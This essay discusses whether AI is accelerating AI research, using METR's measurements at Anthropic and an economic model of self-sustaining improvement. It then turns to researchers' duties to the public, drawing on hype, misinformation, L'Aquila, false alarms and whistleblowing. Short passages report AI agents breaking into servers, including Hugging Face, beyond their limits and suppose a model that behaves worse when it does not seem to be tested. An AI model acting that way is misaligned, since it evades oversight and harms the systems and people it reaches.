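| November | METR, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 |
| November | METR, all developers' models | 1.4 |

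Some of the figures measure how much AI speeds up research, and others measure how fast test scores rise for whatever reason. But nearly all of them lie between 1.4 and 2, and the public dispute over whether the factor has reached two makes the estimates look further apart than they are. The dispute matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the report and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold.

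### Who can check

In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). The report relied on a survey of how staff used the model, and METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that research might speed up a great deal well before AI could do all of it, a criticism that looks good now.

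METR's conclusions are much harder to check, because Anthropic's redactions extend even to the analysis of what might hold progress back. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to verify. He says the details were withheld because they are commercially sensitive and because they could serve rivals as "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, and the second is awkward for anyone who wants openness for the sake of safety. McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions and promises a separate analysis by Anthropic.

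Much of the public evidence therefore depends on one nonprofit, METR, which produces the time horizons, assessed Anthropic and employs the lead author of the main economic study of the loop. Its November report covers only Anthropic, and the public has no comparable measurement of any speed-up at OpenAI or Google.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A doubled pace could be the start of an explosion, or it could be a single step up followed by steady progress at the new rate. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to tell these apart. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up progress without any growth in inputs from outside, such as researchers and training chips. In their model this happens when the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

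(return to research) × (extra research effort per unit of capability) × (extra capability from better algorithms) > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They take the last quantity from Epoch's data, in which making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 points to the ECI. The middle quantity then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching models made its research 15% more productive.

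Hardly anyone has measured that middle quantity, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made programmers faster. If Anthropic's staff are now four times as productive, each point added (ln 4)/16, or about 9%, to their productivity. The whole product is then about 0.56, and φ × r would also be 0.56 in the growth model from the case for a near singularity. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over those 16 points.

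The 9% is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and because people's work is only one of the inputs to research. But the threshold is also uncertain. The calculation assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a figure from a study published in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a newer estimate of ten times, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, and 9% would then be enough. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assume. In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would mean that each unit of effort achieves less, which would raise the threshold again.

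The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the latest models may bring more per point than the earlier ones. The October polls illustrate this. If staff really became twice as productive by moving from Claude Mythos 5 to the best internal model, the gain per point would pass the 15% threshold if the new model was less than about 4.5 points better. The polls are too weak to establish that, but a good experiment could. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial to measure how much an increase in capability adds to researchers' output.

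They conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet but appears to be getting stronger. Two of them, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What could hold it back

An acceleration might also begin and then fade, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. In their simple example, training a model involves two necessary processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing power for that process to almost nothing, the total falls only by half. Further progress then has to come from the other process. Some kinds of efficiency also have a low limit. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its output.

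The computing power needed for experiments may be a tighter limit. In 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute for the final training of the models it released, and most of the rest for experiments and other trial runs, so a fixed supply of chips could hold automated researchers back. Some improvements to algorithms also help only in larger training runs, so better software may be of little use until a company has more hardware. The supply of hardware also depends on politics. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects.

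METR looked for limits at Anthropic that could end the acceleration of AI progress and, according to Infobae, saw no evidence of a major one in algorithms, compute or data for the next twelve months. This counts against the idea that the acceleration is about to end. But METR has little confidence in the finding, because its understanding of the possible limits changed several times during the investigation.

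### The work that still needs people

The loop's strength will depend heavily on whether AI learns to decide what to try next. The evidence is mixed. When Anthropic compared Claude's decisions with its researchers', Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. The best models usually beat people given 8 to 40 hours to make a program faster or a model more accurate, but they still fail most of the time at difficult debugging.

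*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested something closer to a researcher's whole job. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from two papers that were not yet public. The agents did all the engineering, but each paper's authors rejected the results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended much the same way. Two papers are a small sample, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else answers their own question. But they also know best what a good answer would look like, and a benchmark score can't replace their judgement.

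In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam reached a similar conclusion from OpenAI's data. He read the company's results on its real research tasks as flat, even though its models had kept improving on other measures. If he is right, scores can rise for some time without much effect on the work that matters most to the loop. His reading is compatible with METR's, because an assistant that handles the routine parts can help researchers get more done even if it can't do the hardest parts.

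Anthropic currently works this way. METR found that AI mostly helps people with their research rather than making independent contributions, but saw signs that fully autonomous contributions "will play a larger role soon". According to McCandlish's summary, METR thinks AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. The step from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 was therefore not a recursive gain in the strict sense unless Claude's help also made the next step easier, and nobody outside the company can tell whether it did.

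### Agents outside their limits

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in 2026 are good evidence of present risk, especially because both companies noticed late. In the largest case, hundreds of agents worked together, and OpenAI took about a week to establish that they were its own. Some of the breaches Anthropic disclosed at the end of July dated back to April.

The incidents don't show how often agents overstep their limits, because the companies haven't published the number of comparable runs in which the agents stayed within them.

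Break-ins by AI agents are poor evidence about a singularity. An agent that breaks into a server has not built a better agent, and its success does not show whether the next improvement in AI will be easier than the last. But if companies let agents do more AI research, the agents will need access to the systems that train the next models, and a failure to contain them there could be far more serious.

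### The position at the end of November 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio published in February, treats three courses as plausible between now and 2030: progress may slow or level off, for example because data or energy runs short; it may continue at its current rate; or it may accelerate dramatically, for example if AI begins to speed up AI research. METR has since found that AI has begun to speed up research at one leading company, which makes the third course harder to dismiss but doesn't show that the acceleration will be dramatic.

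At the end of November 2026, AI is helping people build better AI, and people still direct the work. METR's measurements show Anthropic's models improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 on easily checked tasks, but outsiders can't examine most of its evidence. The shares of code (May) and of research work (August) are Anthropic's own figures, and the twelvefold productivity gain (October) is its employees' impression. Nobody knows exactly how much of the faster pace is due to AI, whether other companies have sped up as much, or whether progress would keep accelerating if the supply of researchers and chips stopped growing.

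## What researchers owe the public

Most people can't test an unreleased AI model or read the evidence that Anthropic redacted, so they depend on researchers to tell them what AI can do and how dangerous it is. Few researchers would defend lying to the public, but it is harder to decide whether to mention a danger that may turn out to be a software bug, or how openly to contradict an employer.

### The AAAI code

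AAAI, the scientific society whose panel doubted the singularity in 2009, now has a code of ethics for its members. Under the code, AI professionals should tell "the appropriate parties" everything relevant about what a system can do, where it falls short and what might go wrong. They should report any sign of a risk that could lead to harm, and may have to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing. They should also declare conflicts of interest, work only in areas they understand, and respectfully address misleading information about computing.

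These duties can conflict. Suppose an engineer at an AI company notices that a new model behaves worse when it doesn't seem to detect that it is being tested. Her duty to report any sign of risk suggests she should speak up at once. But under the code, "capricious or misguided reporting of risks can itself be harmful", and she should assess the situation carefully first. The company may release the model while she spends three weeks ruling out a bug. But if she reports the behaviour immediately and it is a bug, her colleagues may take her next report less seriously.

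Confidentiality is another difficulty. The code allows her to disclose an employer's secrets only to the appropriate authorities, and only if they are evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's rules or the code itself. A model can have a worrying tendency without anyone having broken a rule. She could argue that releasing it would violate the code's general duty to avoid harm, but if that were enough to justify disclosure, the exception would cover almost anything an employee thinks is harmful.

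AAAI describes its code of ethics as "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems" and puts the public good first. One reasonable way to apply the code is to ask for stronger evidence as the audience for a warning grows. An engineer can show her safety team one odd result, go to a regulator when she has reproduced it, and speak publicly when she can explain which innocent causes she has ruled out. She should move faster if her company is about to do something it can't undo.

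The rule about competence matters most when a researcher speaks in public. She may know a great deal about how models behave in tests but very little about the power grids or viruses through which a disaster might come.

### How researchers create hype

Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, puts much of the responsibility for AI hype on researchers, although people often blame journalists and investors. She defines AI hype as any claim about a system's performance or abilities that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. Empirical support has to come from well-designed, reproducible research, hold outside the original experiment and be stated in precise language. For example, researchers whose model does well on a multiple-choice test should report the score and not claim that the model understands language.

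Thais traces hype to everyday research habits. Researchers test a program on tidy data, and then a hospital uses it on different patients with different scanners. Researchers also leave out margins of error that other scientists would report. Funders want quick results, which rewards people for exaggerating how new their work is and playing down doubts about its safety. Some researchers also cheat. In 2015 a team at the Chinese company Baidu used extra accounts to run its image-recognition program on a well-known test far more often than the rules allowed, which let the team tune the program to the test.

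Loose wording can mislead people even when the research is sound. Thais objects that DeepMind's researchers described a Go program as superhuman and "without human knowledge". They meant it had learned without records of human play, but a reader might imagine a machine that needed nothing from people.

Thais wants researchers to prove that a system works before anyone deploys it, and to report their uncertainty. Public funders should support work that companies neglect, such as better ways to measure reliability. She also recommends outside audits, provided the auditors don't assume that the system works, and thinks regulators could already use laws against fraud and unsafe products.

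Thais's definition of hype suits claims about existing products better than it suits forecasts. She treats the expectation of near-term AGI as hype because nobody has demonstrated that it is coming. But nobody has demonstrated that it is far away either, so a confident forecast of a long wait should count as hype too. Critics can also be wrong about present technology. Thais wrote in 2024 that language models were "perhaps of limited practical utility" and that safe driverless cars were still beyond the immediate horizon, although driverless taxis were already carrying paying passengers in Phoenix and San Francisco.

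The computer scientist Adnan Darwiche had already complained about his colleagues' framing in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (Darwiche, 2017). He argued that neural networks had not reached human-level intelligence, despite some people's claims. Engineers had become better at fitting flexible mathematical functions to large amounts of data, and they had also changed the standard of success. Early researchers measured a translation program against 100% accuracy, because a mistake in an intelligence report could cause a political crisis. Web users value any improvement over 0%, because even a rough idea of a French page is useful to someone who can't read French.

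Darwiche imagines a stranger on a plane asking an AI researcher what has happened in the field. The stranger will be impressed and satisfied if the researcher explains function fitting, but may start worrying about killer machines if the researcher announces a new theory of the mind. Darwiche attributes the public's fear of the singularity entirely to a lack of accurate explanations like the first. He asks senior researchers to put new results in historical perspective, partly because he thinks the field has been "bullied by success" into following whatever currently works.

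It is still useful for readers to ask what counts as success when a company announces a result. But Darwiche's explanation of the method, though accurate, was a poor guide to how far it would go. He questioned whether deep learning could match a competent middle-school pupil on a science test. In 2019 a program that relied heavily on deep learning scored over 90% on the multiple-choice questions from such a test, excluding those with diagrams. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also run on functions fitted to data, so anyone who stopped worrying because of Darwiche's explanation did so too easily.

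### Correcting false claims

Researchers also have to decide what to do about other people's mistakes. In *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018, reprinted in *AI and the Singularity*), Baum recommends preventing false beliefs because they are hard to remove. In experiments he cites, people read that volatile chemicals had caused a fire, then learned that there had been no volatile chemicals. They could repeat the correction but still blamed the chemicals when they explained the fire.

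Baum suggests teaching prominent people about superintelligence before they comment on it, and steering journalists towards questions that are still open. Employees can put pressure on companies that mislead the public. He thinks legal penalties would probably come too slowly to help much. He also wants people who spread false claims to lose some of their reputation. In a field experiment he cites, American state legislators were less likely to make false statements after receiving letters about the damage a fact-checker could do to them. But the fact-checkers found few false statements by legislators in either group, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

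Baum's main example is Steven Pinker, who wrote in 2018 that he knew of no projects to build AGI and that the concept was "barely coherent". Pinker was wrong about the projects, since Baum had counted 45. But Baum also calls the second claim clearly false, although serious critics still make it. He then suggests spreading the message that Pinker is "unenlightened about AI", which would damage Pinker's reputation without telling anyone what he got wrong. Baum knows that such attacks can backfire on the critic. They could also discourage honest people from expressing unpopular doubts or fears.

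Some of Baum's advice is out of date. He warned that telling people "X is false" can strengthen their belief in X, especially if they aren't paying much attention. Later studies have mostly failed to find this effect. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political topics with more than 10,000 participants, and none of the corrections made people believe the false claim more strongly on average. *The Debunking Handbook 2020*, by 22 researchers, recommends stating the fact, mentioning the false claim once, explaining why it is wrong and then repeating the fact.

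Baum's advice to explain a correction in detail has held up better. A researcher correcting the claim that today's AI "can't improve itself" could explain that AI systems already help people build better ones, that people still direct the work, and that nobody knows how long this will last. This takes longer than calling the claim a myth, but it is less likely to mislead people in the opposite direction.

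### False reassurance in L'Aquila

Researchers can mislead people by dismissing a possibility as well as by exaggerating it. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (Butlin and Lappas, 2025) opposes companies attracting investors with promises to build a conscious machine, and also opposes programming a chatbot to insist that it couldn't possibly be conscious. Experts disagree about whether machines could be conscious, so both would give people a false impression.

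The best-known court case about false reassurance followed an earthquake in L'Aquila, in central Italy. Small tremors had shaken the area since October 2008, including more than 100 in March 2009. Giampaolo Giuliani, an amateur who measured radon gas, was alarming people with his predictions. On the morning of 30 March, the regional civil protection office announced that it foresaw no more shocks, but one of magnitude 4.1 struck that afternoon.

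Imperiale and Vanclay (2018), in *Reflections on the L’Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk*, reconstruct what happened next from more than 1,100 pages of court documents. Guido Bertolaso, head of Italy's civil protection department, phoned a regional councillor and told her that officials must never promise there would be no more earthquakes. He then said he was sending the country's best seismologists to L'Aquila to reassure people, and called their meeting a "media move". He said they would explain that a hundred magnitude 4 tremors were better than silence, because they released energy and so the big earthquake would never come.

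The physics was wrong. An earthquake of magnitude 6.3 releases about 2,800 times as much energy as one of magnitude 4, so a hundred of the smaller ones would release less than 4% of the larger one's energy.

The experts met for an hour on the evening of 31 March. They agreed that nobody could predict earthquakes and that the tremors were unlikely to get stronger. Franco Barberi, a volcanologist, added that a big earthquake would strike L'Aquila sooner or later and that the only defence was better planning and stronger buildings. But television viewers saw an interview that Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, had recorded before the meeting. He said scientists had told him there was "no danger", and he suggested that people drink a glass of the local Montepulciano wine instead of worrying.

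A magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck the city at 3:32 a.m. on 6 April and killed 309 people. Prosecutors argued that 29 of them would have left their homes that night if the authorities hadn't reassured them, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*.

In October 2012 a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Newspapers compared the trial to the Inquisition's case against Galileo, and more than 5,000 scientists signed a petition supporting the seven. Alemanno and Lauta (2014), in *The L’Aquila Seven*, reject the comparison to Galileo. They point out that the court punished the scientists for failing to tell people that some risk remained and for judging that risk to be smaller than the science of the time implied, not for failing to predict an earthquake.

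An appeal court cleared the six scientists in November 2014. It held De Bernardinis responsible for 13 of the 29 deaths but reduced his sentence to two years. Mackinnon (2014) reports that the sentence was suspended. Italy's highest court confirmed both decisions a year later. Imperiale and Vanclay explain that the court ruled that the scientists only had to give technical advice, whereas De Bernardinis represented the department responsible for protecting the public.

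The ruling settled who was guilty, but scientists can owe people more than the law requires. By AAAI's standard, an expert who saw the "no danger" interview should have corrected it. Experts could also have told residents, as an international commission under the American seismologist Thomas Jordan explained after the earthquake, that a series of tremors can make a large earthquake many times more likely and still leave the chance below 1%. With that information, a family in a cracked old house might have slept elsewhere for a few nights while their neighbours in a modern building stayed at home, and both choices could have been right by the expected-loss rule.

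In an essay quoted in *Scientists on Trial* (Shaping Tomorrow's World), Jordan said that scientific advisers should be separate from the officials who weigh protective measures against the consequences of false alarms. AI companies often fill both roles, measuring a model's dangers and deciding whether to release it.

False reassurance often goes unpunished because an unlikely disaster usually doesn't happen. *The L’Aquila earthquake case is not “science on trial”* (Etienne and Palermo, 2012) makes a similar point about officials who play down risks and face little penalty for their mistakes. Prosecution changes that, but it can lead to the opposite error, because advisers who fear prison for missing one earthquake have a reason to warn about every tremor.

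### False alarms

False alarms can also lead to deaths, because people who have lost trust in warnings may ignore a true one. In laboratory experiments described in a 1984 book, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told participants to expect an electric shock and then cancelled it. They showed less fear when he threatened them again.

In a 2009 study, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found evidence of the same effect outside the laboratory. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings were false alarms, but the share varied by area. After allowing for other influences on casualties, they found that tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where the false alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical difference between areas. People in those areas may also have differed in ways the study didn't measure, so false alarms might not explain the whole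 difference.

Forecasters shouldn't necessarily do everything they can to avoid false alarms, because the easiest way to have fewer is to warn less often, and then more disasters come without warning. In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salt cost money, but an untreated road that froze cost much more. The researchers varied how often a computer recommended salt unnecessarily. Participants made worse decisions when false alarms were very common or very rare, but a slightly lower rate made no significant difference. They made better decisions, and followed the advice more often, when the forecast included the probability of frost.

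An undated warning about superintelligence never expires, whereas a tornado warning expires within the hour and everyone can see whether the tornado came. People may still treat the undated warning as a false alarm after several uneventful years. A researcher who gives a date risks more public embarrassment, but she also lets people learn how far to trust her.

### Does admitting uncertainty lower trust?

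Many experts hide their doubts because they fear that people will stop listening. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments, with 5,780 participants in total, that tested whether this fear is justified. Participants read facts on subjects such as unemployment, immigration and global warming. Some saw only a single figure, while others also saw a numerical range or a statement that the true figure could be higher or lower. In one experiment, the researchers changed a real article on the BBC News website.

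Participants noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and the source fell only slightly. Most of that loss came from describing the uncertainty in words. Readers can see from a range how wrong the figure might be, but they have to guess if they are told only that "there is some uncertainty."

Another experiment, by Lauren Howe and colleagues in 2019, is closer to the problem with AI because it concerned predictions. They showed 1,174 American adults a forecast of sea-level rise. Adding a best and a worst case to the most likely figure increased the share of people with high trust in the scientists by about eight percentage points. Adding only the worst case didn't increase trust. The gain from the full range disappeared when the scientists added that unpredictable storm surges made it impossible to measure the full effects.

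AI researchers often can't give a range for their uncertainty, because nobody can put firm limits on what a superintelligence might do. If they admit this, they may lose the trust that a range would have given them, but if they leave it out, they mislead people. They can partly avoid the problem by separating what they can measure from what they can't. METR did this in its report on Anthropic, giving a range for the speed-up and listing weaknesses in the evidence that the range might not cover.

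These experiments measured trust soon after people read a short text. They didn't test what happens when a confident opponent appears on the same programme, or when the forecast turns out to be wrong. A forecaster who gave a range should find an error easier to explain than one who promised an exact date, but she may lose the argument during the programme.

### Technology readiness levels

Researchers could more simply tell the public how mature a technology is on a standard scale. NASA has used one since the 1970s, and the European Union uses it for research grants. The modern version has nine technology readiness levels. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principles. At level 3, they have shown experimentally that the main idea can work, and at level 6, engineers have demonstrated a prototype in realistic conditions. At level 9, the finished system has worked in actual use.

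The scale works well for a heat shield, because engineers know what the shield has to do and how hot it will get. A general-purpose AI model, however, has many uses, and it might be at level 9 for drafting emails, level 6 for carrying out a well-specified experiment and level 3 for choosing a research problem. Giving it new tools can change those levels within a day, even if the model stays the same.

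In a 2021 paper, Fernando Martínez-Plumed and colleagues proposed plotting readiness against generality as a partial solution. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner is a mature product that does one job, while a robot that can do any housework is still experimental. This prevents a company from using success at a narrow task as evidence of general ability. It doesn't help much with superintelligence, because level 1 requires that someone has observed the basic principles, and people disagree about whether anyone has.

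A low level also doesn't make a system safe. OpenAI's agents were still being tested when they broke into Hugging Face. Unlike an untested heat shield sitting in a laboratory, an AI agent can cause harm outside the laboratory through an internet connection.

### Who can speak

The people who know most about an unreleased model usually work for the company that built it. They have seen unpublished results, but they also have salaries, shares and confidentiality agreements. When Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* project, left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise the company. He expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After reporters revealed OpenAI's exit agreements, the company let him keep the shares.

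In an open letter that June, he and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies asked for better protection. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the dangers that worried them involved nothing illegal. AAAI's exception to confidentiality has a similar gap.

A California law that took effect in January 2026 protects certain safety staff who report that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the developer has done nothing illegal. It covers reports to the authorities and to managers, but not to newspapers.

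Outsiders can speak more freely if they have something to examine. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The worst program was wrong about nearly 35% of darker-skinned women, while every program was wrong about less than 1% of lighter-skinned men. They could submit photographs as customers did, and Thais credits their study with pushing the companies to improve. Nobody outside a company can run such a test on a model that only its own staff can use.

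Even METR had to accept redactions at Anthropic, and it would need the company's permission to return. A regulator with a legal right to see the evidence would be more independent, but it would need staff who could understand the evidence.

Insiders are most useful as witnesses to things other people can't see. Someone like Jacob Coxon can tell the public what his colleagues said and how the company's tests turned out. His forecast for the world in 2030 deserves no special trust just because he worked there, since what happens will also depend on governments, rival companies and defenders, and he may know no more about them than an outsider.

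### Rewriting a loose claim

"AI will soon improve itself" is a typical claim a researcher might make in an interview. It leaves open whether AI has to do all the work or only help, and "soon" could mean next spring or the 2040s.

An imaginary researcher at an AI company could have said this at the end of November 2026:

> I think there is a 40% chance that, by the end of 2027, AI will make at least one leading company's models improve three times as fast as they would without AI's help. An outside evaluator with access to the company's data would have to confirm it. METR's estimates for Anthropic imply that the speedup is now about 1.7 times, but it could be much lower or higher. I am assuming that no law or agreement slows the work down and that companies can keep buying chips. I own shares in my employer, and I can't publish some of my evidence. I will raise my probability to 60% if the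 best outside estimate of the speedup next June is 2 or more, and lower it to 25% if it is below 2.

The 40% is invented, but readers could check a real figure in the same form because they would know when to look and what to look for. They would also know that the forecast wouldn't count if a new law stopped the research or if no evaluator got access to the data. The researcher doesn't claim that an explosion will follow or that anyone will die, so nobody can fairly quote her in support of either claim.

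Readers can also use the last two sentences of her statement to check whether her numbers are consistent. Her present figure should be the average of the two figures she might move to, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is. If the chance of a high estimate in June is *p*, then 60*p* + 25(1 − *p*) = 40, and *p* is about 43%. If she tells a colleague that a high estimate is 80% likely, her figure for the end of 2027 should already be 53%, not 40%. Either she hasn't thought it through or she is giving the public a lower number than she believes.

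Her statement is too long for a headline, and an editor who shortens it may cut the wrong parts. She should therefore supply a short version herself, such as "AI has a 40% chance of tripling one company's progress by 2028, employee estimates".
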